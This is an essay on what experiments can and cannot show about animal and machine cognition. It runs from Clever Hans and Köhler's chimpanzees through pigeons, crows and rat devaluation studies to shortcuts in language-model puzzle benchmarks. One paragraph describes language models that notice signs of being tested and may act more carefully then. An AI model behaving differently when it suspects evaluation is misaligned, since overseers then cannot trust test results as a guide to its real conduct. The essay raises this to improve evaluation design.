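Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre, which helps explain why the commission missed it.

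Once Pfungst knew the cue, he could make Hans give any answer he liked. If he lowered his head without asking anything, Hans started tapping in 29 trials out of 30. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four and waited until 14, Hans tapped 14. These results are even better evidence than the failures that Hans was following the cue, because a horse that was merely bad at arithmetic or in a bad mood would not make exactly the mistakes the experimenter had chosen.

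In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes the cue as a facial expression that Pfungst could not suppress. But Pfungst reported that a questioner could turn his back and still get an answer, and that Hans failed when the questioner deliberately suppressed the movement that served as the cue.

Hans used a different cue when fetching cloths. Von Osten turned his head and body towards the cloth he wanted, and Hans walked in that direction. Von Osten asked for the green cloth 25 times, and Hans brought it at the first attempt only six times. In 73 per cent of his errors with von Osten, Hans went to the place next to the right one. These errors depended on the cloths' positions rather than their colours, as one would expect if Hans was following the direction von Osten was facing.

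### Pfungst in the horse's place

Von Osten might have been unusual, so Pfungst took the part of the horse himself. He asked 25 people, one at a time, to stand beside him and concentrate on a number. He tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same movements as Hans's questioners. None knew the purpose of the experiment, and only a few ever noticed that they had moved.

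Pfungst later used a system of levers to record the head movements of four people. The jerk averaged about one millimetre, and he reacted to it in about 0.3 seconds, close to his estimate of Hans's reaction time. These experiments show that honest people commonly give the cue, and that someone who doesn't know the question can tap the right number by reacting to the cue.

### Removing information instead of adding difficulty

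The controls refuted the claim that Hans worked out his answers, and showed that he could see movements that people watching for them had missed. Pfungst thought Hans had picked up this ability as an unintended by-product of von Osten's lessons. The controls do not show whether Hans merely had a habit of stopping when a head jerked, or knew that stopping then would bring him a carrot. They also provide little evidence about whether a horse could learn to count, because Hans had never needed to.

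Harder questions would not have exposed Hans. Pfungst remarked that Hans would have had no difficulty with the logarithm of 1000, and such successes would only have made him look cleverer. His difficulties had little to do with arithmetic. The number one was hard for him because questioners who had only just begun to concentrate tended to relax too late. Von Osten once asked how much Hans must add to the numerator of 7/8 to make a whole number, and Hans repeatedly tapped too many times. When asked the same about 5/8, he immediately tapped three.

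Pfungst instead kept the questions easy and removed the cues Hans might have been using to answer them. A horse that can add two and three should be able to do it even when the questioner doesn't know the answer or is out of sight.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

Tests of language models can also contain information their designers did not mean to provide. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the coloured-grid study by Mitchell's group. The study used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6 per cent of them, and people did so for 73 per cent.

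o3 stated the intended rule for 72.7 per cent of its correct grids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 72.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for 80.3 per cent. People did so for 91.1 per cent of the correct grids whose rules the researchers could classify. Nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and counting these as failures lowers the figure to 74.0 per cent. The gap between people and models is therefore less certain than it appears from Mitchell's rounded figures.

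In this comparison, people saw the puzzles in colour, while the models received a digit for each colour. The digits were meant to be arbitrary labels, but unlike colours, they have an order. In one puzzle about "above" and "below", o3 identified the cells it needed as those with the largest number. This worked in both examples only because the designers happened to give that colour a higher digit.

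The researchers tried removing this information by replacing the digits with symbols such as question marks. In a preliminary test on two related sets of puzzles, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the easier set fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. On the harder set, it fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17 per cent. GPT-5.2 kept most of its success on the easier set, whereas Hans lost almost all of his. The drop might come from losing numerical shortcuts, but the test can't rule out two other causes: GPT-5.2 may have trained on puzzles written in digits, or rows of symbols may be harder for it to process.

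Beger and colleagues found the opposite error when they gave the models pictures. The model o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent, so judging it by its grids alone would have underestimated its ability to find the rules.

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

Pfungst's human subjects could not report their own head movements, and a model's account of how it solved a puzzle may also be wrong. Beger and colleagues found that the model's stated rule described the grid it had produced in over 90 per cent of cases. For correct grids, this is weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because a shortcut may lead to the same grid as the intended rule.

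Wrong grids are more informative. In 52.1 per cent of the cases where o3 got a grid wrong, it stated a rule that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. Its stated rules matched its grids in 98 per cent of all cases, so most of these wrong grids must be the ones its stated rule would produce. o3 was therefore probably often using the rule it stated. But the rules were not very stable. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, each model gave the same type of rule every time in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases.

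A better test would use new grids on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different results. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *ConceptARC at Scale*, which has 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. An accidental pattern is less likely to hold across all ten. They tested newer models whose weights are public. The best model got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. Some of these failures may come from shortcuts and others from slips in applying the right rule.

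Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. In it, the puzzles clustered mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by ideas such as "inside and outside". The models therefore represent something that different puzzles have in common, but this representation may not determine their answers.

The test setting can be a cue. Some language models now write, partway through a task, that they suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when a task shows signs of being a test, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Counting such statements does not solve the problem, because a model may respond to the signs without mentioning them. An experimenter would have to give the model the same task with and without those signs and compare its behaviour.

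## Apes with sticks, pigeons with a box and a crow with a wire

Hans fooled people because nobody knew what he could see while they questioned him. Observers can also go wrong by not knowing what an animal did before the test. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 to 1917, believed that they sometimes solved problems by insight. He meant that they saw how the parts of a situation fitted together and acted on that, without having to find the answer by chance. Much of the later argument was about what his chimpanzees had already learned to do with sticks and boxes.

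### Köhler's case for insight

Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, shared Hobhouse's objection that Thorndike's cats often could not see how the mechanisms worked. In his own experiments, the animal could see both the food and a roundabout way to reach it, but could not go straight to it.

Köhler tried simple versions on a dog and some hens. When he put food on the far side of a railing, the dog hesitated, turned right round and ran out of the blind alley and round the railing in one smooth curve. The hens mostly rushed up and down in front of the wire. Sometimes a hen zigzagged by chance to a spot with a short way round, and then ran the rest without a break. Köhler thought the difference was obvious to anyone who watched. His criterion for insight was a continuous action, often after a pause, that fits the whole layout from the start, rather than a string of separate movements that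 happens to end at the food.

In January 1914 Köhler shut six young chimpanzees in a room with fruit nailed to the roof in one corner and a wooden box about two and a half metres away. All six jumped for the fruit and missed. One of them, Sultan, gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed on it and jumped. This was about five minutes after Köhler put up the fruit, but only a few seconds passed between Sultan's pause at the box and his first bite.

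The most famous solution was less straightforward. In April Köhler gave Sultan two bamboo tubes, one thin enough to fit into the end of the other, and put fruit outside the bars, beyond the reach of either tube. Sultan failed for more than an hour. He fetched a box, which didn't help, and pushed one tube along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit, but could not pull the fruit in. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a tube as a hint, but this didn't help either. He then stopped the experiment and left Sultan with the tubes and a keeper to watch him. The keeper reported that within about five minutes Sultan was playing with the tubes on top of the box, happened to hold them in a straight line and pushed the thin one into the thick one. Sultan then jumped up, ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana.

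Köhler accepted that Sultan had joined the tubes by accident. He thought what Sultan did next was more important, because people also make discoveries by accident and then understand what they have found. Sultan put the tubes back together whenever they fell apart, and some days later he made a longer pole out of three. Köhler once gave him a thick tube that was closed at both ends. Sultan raised the thin tube to insert it, stopped, looked at the other end of the thick one and dropped them both. After Köhler cut the closed part away, Sultan immediately tried to join the tubes.

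When the fruit hung too high for one box, the chimpanzees had to stack two. Köhler found that they got the idea of adding a second box fairly easily but had trouble making it stay in place. The first time Sultan picked up a second box, he waved it about in the air above the first, and several of the others later did much the same. Even when they built, they tended to push and turn the upper box until it happened to hold. After Sultan's first success, Köhler helped by stacking the boxes for him four times, and he did the same three times in his experiments with three of the others. One of these, Grande, eventually built towers of four boxes.

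The fumbling in the stacking experiments helped Köhler answer critics who said that apparent insight was a series of chance movements linked by success. He could watch the same animals relying on chance, and their behaviour looked nothing like Sultan's first run with the box.

Some of the chimpanzees' mistakes are perhaps better evidence than their successes. When one stick was too short, Chica held a second, shorter one flat against it and went on reaching, although this added nothing to its length. Rana held two little sticks end to end in her hand, so that they looked like one long stick, and tried to climb it. The chimpanzees are unlikely to have learned these tricks through reward, because the tricks don't work. The mistakes suggest that Chica and Rana were trying to get a better tool but had very little idea of how to join two sticks into one.

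Koko, who was about three years old, is a harder case for Köhler. He dragged a box under some fruit within fifteen minutes of first facing the problem. A few minutes later, with the fruit in a new place, he dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short and began knocking it about in a rage. He did not solve the problem again for nineteen days. By the standard Thorndike had applied to the cats in his latch box, Koko had not inferred what to do. It seemed to Köhler that Koko remembered only that the box was somehow relevant.

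### What the chimpanzees had done before

Köhler knew little about his animals' pasts. Sultan was already expert with sticks when the experiments began, and nobody knew what the adult female, Tschego, had done in Cameroon before her capture. Nueva had been at the station for only three days when she raked in fruit with a stick, about seven minutes after first seeing the fruit. But shortly before the test she had scraped the ground with the same stick and pushed banana skins into a heap.

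*Play* (Bruner, Jolly and Sylva, 1976), a collection of research on the subject, includes two attempts to find out how much such experience matters. In the first, published in 1945, the American psychologist Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees the problem of raking in food with a stick. Only one, Jojo, had ever been seen handling sticks, and he solved it immediately. Another succeeded after accidentally touching the food with the stick and noticing that it moved. The other four failed to solve it in half an hour. All six then had sticks in their home cage for three days and played with them. When Birch tested them again, every one solved the problem within 20 seconds.

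This is a striking change, but all six animals had sticks between the tests, so there was no comparison group without them. The four that failed at first had also spent half an hour on the problem itself. A second study, by Kathy Sylva and two colleagues, included a comparison group. Children aged three to five had to clamp two sticks together to get a piece of chalk out of a box. Of the 36 who got no preparation, 8 per cent managed it unaided, compared with 39 per cent of those who had first played freely with the sticks and clamps and 41 per cent of those who had watched an adult put the sticks together. Some of the benefit of play may have come from patience, since the children who had played were also slower to give up.

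The psychologist Paul Schiller tested whether chimpanzees join sticks when they gain nothing by it. He gave each of 52 recently fed chimpanzees, alone in its cage, a stick in two parts. Nineteen of the 20 adults fitted the parts together within 15 minutes, most almost at once. About half of those between five and eight years old did so, and none of those under five. When he put food out of reach, no animal joined the parts to get it unless it had already joined them in play.

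Schiller concluded that chimpanzees develop a stock of ways of handling objects as they mature, and later learn through reward to use some of them on problems. He thought Köhler had been too generous in interpreting Sultan's behaviour. Sultan had once gnawed down a board too wide for his tube, as if to make it fit. Schiller replied that frustrated chimpanzees chew sticks anyway, mostly at the ends, and that this sometimes happens to help. The behaviour Köhler described is hard to explain as mere anger, since Sultan worked almost entirely on one end and kept testing whether it would go in, but the description covers only one animal on what Köhler himself called an especially bright day.

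Schiller's figures also pose a problem for his own account. The chimpanzees that joined the sticks for food needed eight to ten trials of five minutes each, although they had joined them readily in play. They already had the movement, so they must have been missing something else. Emil Menzel made a similar point in 1972 about a group of young chimpanzees that began to use poles as ladders. They had been leaning poles against walls and climbing them since they were a year old, but they seemed to start using them on purpose almost overnight, after one or two accidents. He asked why one accident should be lucky when all the earlier ones had not been. Nobody had shown what the difference was, and a long history of play does not explain it by itself.

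### Eleven pigeons and a toy banana

Researchers could only guess at most of the chimpanzees' relevant past experience. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) used pigeons because they could provide the relevant experience themselves. Pigeons do not normally push boxes or climb on them to reach things, so if a pigeon did either, the researchers would know it had learned to do so in training. They recreated Köhler's box problem with a small cardboard box and a toy banana, which the birds had learned to peck for grain. The birds that went through the full training learned the following.

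1. They pushed the box towards a green spot on the wall of the chamber. The experimenters kept moving the spot and stopped rewarding pushes when it was absent. The banana was never there during this training, which took between one and eight weeks.
2. They climbed onto the box and pecked the banana hanging above it. Here the box was fixed in place, so they could not push it under the banana.
3. They spent time alone with the banana out of reach, until they no longer jumped or flew at it.

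In the test, the banana hung out of reach near the edge of the chamber, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana, turned around and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, looking up at the banana and correcting its course. Each bird stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana.

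Other birds got only part of this training:

| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a spot, climbing and pecking, not jumping at the banana | 4 | All solved it, one only after 24 minutes, most of them under bright film lights |
| The same, but still free to jump at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew at it for several minutes, then solved it at about 7 minutes |
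| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed the box about aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Pecking the banana, but no climbing | 2 | Neither reached it, even with the box already underneath |

The table has only one to four birds in each row, so it is a set of demonstrations rather than a measurement. Still, birds that had learned both to aim the box and to climb on it combined the two skills, while birds that lacked one of them failed or had to rely on luck.

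Epstein and colleagues offered an explanation that does not rely on insight. At first the sight of the banana prompted one kind of behaviour and the sight of the box another, and the conflict between them looked like puzzlement. The bird soon stopped reaching for the banana, because reaching had recently gone unrewarded. It then turned more towards the box and began to push it. When the box arrived under the banana, the bird saw the same scene in which it had learned to climb and peck, so it climbed and pecked.

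The weak point is the direction of the push. Nobody had rewarded these birds for pushing anything towards a banana, and the experimenters admitted that they did not know why the birds did it. Their one clue was that birds that had learned to push towards the spot, but not to peck the banana, ignored the banana until they learned to peck it, and then pushed the box towards it. Perhaps the birds would push towards any target that had become important. But a pigeon that knew what pushing does to a box, and what standing on one makes possible, would also push towards a banana only if it wanted to peck it.

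Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested whether pigeons have such knowledge. They reproduced the original result but concluded that the birds did not grasp the connection between means and end. Pigeons can still solve fairly complex problems by combining skills in this way. In Epstein (1987), *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, a bird that had also learned to open a door solved the problem when the box was behind the door.

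The pigeons met Köhler's criterion, since their solutions came after a pause, started suddenly and ran smoothly to the goal. Sudden success is therefore not enough to show insight, because someone who had seen only the test, and not the weeks of training, could not have told which of the two produced the solution. Thorndike's gradual curves were likewise not enough to show that his animals lacked insight.

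The pigeon experiment shows one way to produce the performance, but Sultan may have solved his problems differently. Epstein and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees and children have probably had similar experiences before they succeed, but nobody had spent weeks rewarding Sultan for pushing boxes towards targets. The chimpanzees were also much more flexible about what they climbed on. Once they could use a box, they also used tables, stones and coils of wire, and Sultan pulled the keeper under the fruit by the hand and climbed onto his shoulders. Sultan's refusal to join the closed tube suggests that he checked whether a tool would work before using it, although by then he had joined many tubes and could have learned which ones fit.

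The same chimpanzees also acted from habit. Köhler often showed visitors how the animals swung a door open to reach fruit hanging near it. After about twenty successes, they began to try the door even when other methods were easier and the door was almost impossible to use. He thought they had understood the solution when they first found it, and that repetition had turned it into a habit. If so, a chimpanzee's later success may have a different cause from its first, even if the two look the same.

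### Betty's wire

In 2002 a crow at Oxford named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Training alone did not seem able to explain this. Betty was a New Caledonian crow, a species that makes hooked tools from twigs in the wild. In the experiment, she and a male had to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift the bucket. She bent the straight wire on the fifth trial, after the male carried off the hooked one.

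Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, then gave the birds only straight wire. There were ten trials, excluding those in which a bird dropped the wire irretrievably into the tube. Betty bent the wire and got the food in nine of them, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. She usually wedged one end in sticky tape and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used hooks before but had never seen anyone bend one, and her only known experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe-cleaners a year earlier. The experimenters thought her method differed from anything seen in the wild and would probably not work on natural materials.

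However, Betty had been caught in the wild as a young bird, and at the time very few people had watched wild crows make hooks up close. For *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues temporarily kept 18 wild-caught crows in aviaries and gave them plant stems and logs with food in drilled holes. The birds made 85 hooked tools, and ten of the 18 deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of theirs. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One wedged the stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull on soft wire makes a sharp bend.

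Betty may therefore have bent the wire just as crows of her species ordinarily bend twigs. Wild-caught crows vary, so the discovery does not show that she had ever bent a twig. But it offers a rival explanation that nobody had in 2002, and the original experiment had no control to rule it out. Rutz and colleagues suggest a simple control, a task in which the bird can get the food without bending the wire. A crow that bends wire to make a hook would have no reason to bend it in this task, but one that routinely bends pliable tools might do so anyway.

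The records from 2002 contain a little evidence on this. In all but one trial, Betty tried the straight wire for some seconds before she started to bend it. We would expect this if she bent the wire because it had failed, but a routine that starts after a short delay or some frustration would look the same. In later experiments, she had to bend some aluminium strips and straighten others. She found new ways to bend them, and she straightened the strip in four of the five trials that required it. A fixed habit of adding a bend cannot explain this. However, she developed her techniques over several trials, so she may have learned some of them during the tests.

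Rooks are now stronger evidence than Betty that a bird can make hooks without a ready-made routine. The University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt 'clever crow' rethink* notes that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket, in an experiment published in 2009, and rooks are not known to use foraging tools in the wild. But they do build nests, and nobody has yet established whether they bend material to do so.

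Even if Betty did not invent bending, she could still have understood what it does. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, a 2018 study, counts tool-making as innovative only if it lies outside the animal's habitual repertoire, and by that definition Betty's hooks may not qualify. But that definition concerns where a movement came from, and an animal can inherit a movement, or pick it up in play, and still learn what result it brings. An individual can also fail to invent a tool and still understand its use. Children mostly fail to invent the hook before the age of about eight, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a 2017 study of cockatoos, but few people would conclude that a seven-year-old doesn't know what a hook is for.

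Nobody has given the crows a control like the one Moore and Stuttard used with the pole-rubbing cats, but the birds seem to take account of a tool's shape. When Rutz and his colleagues gave eight crows a stick with one straight end and one slightly curved end, all of them probed for food with the curved end. Five also bent straight hooked sticks before using them. An inherited preference for curved tools could produce both results. To find out whether a crow knows what the curve is for, researchers would have to give it a task in which only a straight tool works and see whether it stops bending its tools.

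## Changing the reward after learning: rats and language models

Experimenters can test what an animal knows about an act by changing how much it wants the result, while keeping the task the same. Suppose one of Thorndike's cats has learned to pull a loop for fish, and then gets ill from eating fish outside the box. Back in the box, the cat should pull less if it knows that pulling the loop brings fish, but as readily as before if it pulls only out of habit.

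If the cat pulled the loop and got more of the nasty fish, that experience would weaken a habit too, and either cat would soon stop. Experimenters therefore test the animal before it can learn anything new about the act, usually by giving no food. Both cats would eventually stop pulling a loop that brought nothing, but the cat that knows pulling the loop brings fish should pull less from the start. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

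### Rats in a maze without food

A similar early experiment raised the value of a result instead of lowering it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, and another never did. A third group found the box empty for ten days, then found food there on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that on day 12 these rats did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

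Thorndike thought that food reinforces the turns that lead to it. If so, ten days in the maze without food should have taught the rats nothing, and one meal should not have had the same effect as eleven. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout while the goal box was empty, but had no reason to use what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Ormrod (2008) points out that the rats also improved somewhat while they were getting no food. Something other than food must have favoured the correct turns, perhaps the relief of leaving the maze. The rats could then have formed weak habits of making those turns, which they performed more vigorously once food had excited them. So the experiment counts against the claim that rats learn only when they get food, but it leaves open what they learned.

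Another version is harder to explain by habit. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Because they had ignored the food and water earlier, they had not been rewarded with either for running to those places. They seem to have learned where each thing was and then combined this with what they now wanted.

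### Pressing a lever for food that has turned bad

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received another kind of food whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food, and the others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

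When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it produced no food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill and disliked a food they had eaten in the same chamber, so neither sickness nor a general dislike of the chamber can explain the difference. In a later test where pressing produced food again, Adams and Dickinson also found that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have retained something about which food pressing the lever had produced.

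Dickinson later recalled that the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned still pressed the lever sometimes. He and Adams suspected that these remaining presses were habit. A rat can therefore know what pressing produces and also press out of habit, and a devaluation test measures how much of its behaviour depends on that knowledge.

An experiment with only one lever leaves other explanations open. The lever might have come to remind the rats of the food they had earned, and a reminder of something nauseating could put them off even if they didn't know that pressing produced it. Illness might also suppress some activities more than others. In 1985 the psychologists Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave each rat two actions and two rewards. Pressing a lever might earn food pellets, for example, while pulling a chain earned sugar solution. They then devalued one of the rewards and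 let the rats choose between the lever and the chain, with no reward for either. The rats did less of the action that had earned the devalued reward.

If the rats had merely felt unwell, lost their appetite or disliked the box, they would have cut back on both acts. To cut back only on the act that earned the devalued food, they needed a record of which food each act produced. The lever and the chain could still each have reminded the rats of a different food. Experimenters can rule this out by having the rat push a single pole left for one food and right for the other, so that both acts involve the same object.

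The effect also occurs without illness. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes rats that had learned to press two levers for two rewards. The experimenters let them eat their fill of one reward, then gave them both levers for five minutes without food. Rats in all three groups pressed less on the lever whose reward they had just eaten. Other researchers have used devaluation with quail that learned an act by watching another bird.

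### Tasting the food again

After a food has made a rat ill, the rat may need to taste it again to learn that it no longer likes it. In experiments from the early 1990s, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar solution in one session and made them ill immediately afterwards. When these rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it as much as rats whose illness had come too late to be connected with the sugar. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before then. Rescorla, however, found that a single bout of illness was enough to reduce the action that had earned the food paired with it, even without a second taste.

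*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) suggests why the results differed. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two acts in sequence for a drink. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session with sugar solution, eight rats became ill immediately and eight became ill six hours later. The next day, with no drink on offer, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second act less than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again made them perform the first act less but had no further effect on the second.

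Balleine and colleagues think two processes were involved. Signals for food partly control an act performed just before the food arrives, and these signals lose their effect as soon as the food has been paired with illness. An earlier act depends on the value the animal has learned to place on the food, and that value changes only when the animal tastes the food again. In Dickinson and Balleine's earlier experiments, pressing the lever was the first of two acts, because the rats then had to push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's experiments had no panel.

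This makes both possible results of a devaluation test harder to interpret. A rat that keeps pressing may know what pressing earns but not yet know that the food has become nasty, while a rat that stops may be reacting to a food signal that has lost its appeal.

### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on how much the animal wants the result. Heyes and Dickinson's account also requires the animal to represent its act as causing that result, which experimenters can test by changing what the act does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes one such procedure, in which animals that have learned to press a lever for food press less once they get the same food whether they press or not.

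Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, made a more drastic change. He trained 40 hungry chicks to eat from a cup and then put them, one at a time, in a long, narrow alley. Photocells tracked each chick's silhouette, and whenever the chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of them and half as far for the other 20.

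Suppose the cup starts a distance *d* ahead and the chick walks a distance *x* towards it. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap becomes

*d* − *x* + 2*x* = *d* + *x*

so every step forward makes it wider. The chick can reach the food only by walking a distance *d* the other way. If the cup moves half as far, the gap becomes *d* − *x*/2, and the chick reaches it after walking twice the usual distance. Both groups therefore had to deal with a strange moving cup, but only one had to walk away from it.

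Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. For half the chicks in each group only the cup moved, and for the rest all the visible surroundings moved with it.

| What moved | Successful trials when chicks had to walk away | Successful trials when chicks had to walk further |
|---|---|---|
| The cup | 35% | 99% |
| The cup and all the surroundings | 22% | 94% |

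Even after a hundred trials, most of the chicks still chased the food away. The failures were not due to weakness or lack of hunger, because when Hershberger switched off the motor at the end, all four groups succeeded in at least 96 per cent of trials.

By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, the chicks' approach to food does not depend on a belief that walking forward brings the food nearer. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* treats it as a tendency to approach signals of food whatever the consequences, which the chicks had to overcome. Hershberger instead thought that an animal walks to make the food look nearer and keeps correcting its course by what it sees. When the apparatus reversed the feedback, each correction made the error larger. On this view, the chick has a goal, but the mechanism it uses to pursue that goal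 works only where walking forward brings things closer.

Some chicks did better than the averages suggest. When only the cup moved, most chicks learned at first to walk to a piece of glittery tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. They then began to turn towards the cup too early, chased it away and got steadily worse. Apparently, the sight of the food overrode something useful they had learned. One chick whose whole surroundings moved failed only six of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the alley facing the wall, and looked down at the cup only once the tape was directly in front of it.

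The chicks were four days old at the start and had hardly walked anywhere, so the finding may not apply to older birds. But it shows that even behaviour as sensible as walking towards food can be insensitive to its result. The rats' lever-pressing is better evidence of knowledge because rats did not evolve to press levers.

### Rats that ignore devaluation

Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats are sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but insensitive after much longer training. The reward schedule also seems to matter. Rats tend to stay sensitive when pressing the lever faster brings more food, and they form habits more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time, so that extra presses gain little.

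An insensitive rat might not have acquired the aversion. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a test of this. The experimenters trained rats to press one lever or another depending on a signal, then repeatedly made some of them ill after they ate the sugar pellets they had been earning. These rats came to eat far fewer of the pellets, but when pressing produced nothing, they pressed as much as rats that had not been made ill. They pressed less than those rats only when the lever delivered pellets again. So they had acquired the aversion, but it did not affect their pressing until the pellets returned, as expected of a habit.

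It is less clear that long training does the same to people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reports that the psychologist Sanne de Wit and her colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time. This does not show that people have no habits, since a few laboratory sessions may be too little training, or thinking about the purpose of a task may keep people attentive to its results. But researchers cannot assume that a highly practised human act is a habit just because it would be one in a rat.

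### Habits that look like planning

After devaluation, an experimenter has only a short time to observe a change in behaviour before the animal learns from the test itself. In the two-step task, an animal or person makes hundreds of choices, and researchers look for signs of planning in how each choice depends on the previous trial.

Suppose a rat chooses between a left and a right door. The left door leads to room X 80 per cent of the time and to room Y the rest of the time, while the right door does the reverse. In one room the rat finds food on 80 per cent of visits, and in the other on 20 per cent. From time to time the two rooms swap their chances of food.

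On one trial the rat takes the left door, which rarely leads to Y, but ends up in Y and finds food there. A simple habit would make it take the left door again, because that choice was just rewarded. A planner would reason that Y is probably the room with food and take the right door, which usually leads there. Researchers have therefore treated switching doors after an unusual but rewarded trial as a sign of planning.

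Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed with simulations in 2015 that this inference can be mistaken. A learner can produce the planner's choices from habits alone, if its habits respond to a richer description of the situation, including what happened on the previous trial. In the example, four habits are enough:

- after food in X, go left
- after food in Y, go right
- after no food in X, go right
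- after no food in Y, go left

Ordinary reward can teach these habits. If the two rooms are equally likely to be good at first, finding food in Y raises the probability that Y is good to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If Y is good, the right door leads to food with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and if it is bad, with probability 0.32. After food in Y, going right leads to food on about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 61 per cent of trials, and going left on 39 per cent. A rat doesn't need to do this arithmetic, because over many trials it gets more food by going right after food in Y, and that habit grows stronger.

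This rat has no record of where either door leads, just as Block's machine has no understanding of conversation. To distinguish it from a planner, an experimenter could swap the rooms behind the doors, let the rat discover the swap on visits without food, and then see which door it chooses. The planner should reverse its choices, while the rat with four habits should keep making its old ones until it has missed some food as a result. Researchers can also look for signs of planning inside an artificial network.

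A related problem affects some studies of planning in other animals. *What can associative learning do for planning?* describes a simulated associative learner that reproduced key patterns in the results of two experiments, one on orangutans and bonobos and the other on ravens. The simulation shows that the experiments could not rule out associative learning, but it does not show that the apes and ravens learned this way.

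### Facts that a language model learns but does not reuse

A language model may be unable to use information from a sentence it read in training. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because most AI systems lack latent learning. In their view, a network learns information in a form suited to its training task, and then has trouble applying that information to a sufficiently different task.

The simplest example from Lampinen and colleagues is a model that trains on "Plato taught Aristotle". It may learn to say whom Plato taught, but fail when someone asks who taught Aristotle. The model can reverse the relation, since it answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. Suppose, more abstractly, that a model trains on an input *x* and a task *t*, and learns to produce *f*(*x*, *t*). It has also learned a different task *t*′ from other examples, and could produce *f*(*x*, *t*′) if *x* were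 available. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on *x* with *t* will in general not enable the model to do *t*′ later, when *x* is no longer available. In a maze, *t* could be finding one object and *t*′ finding another that the agent passed on the way.

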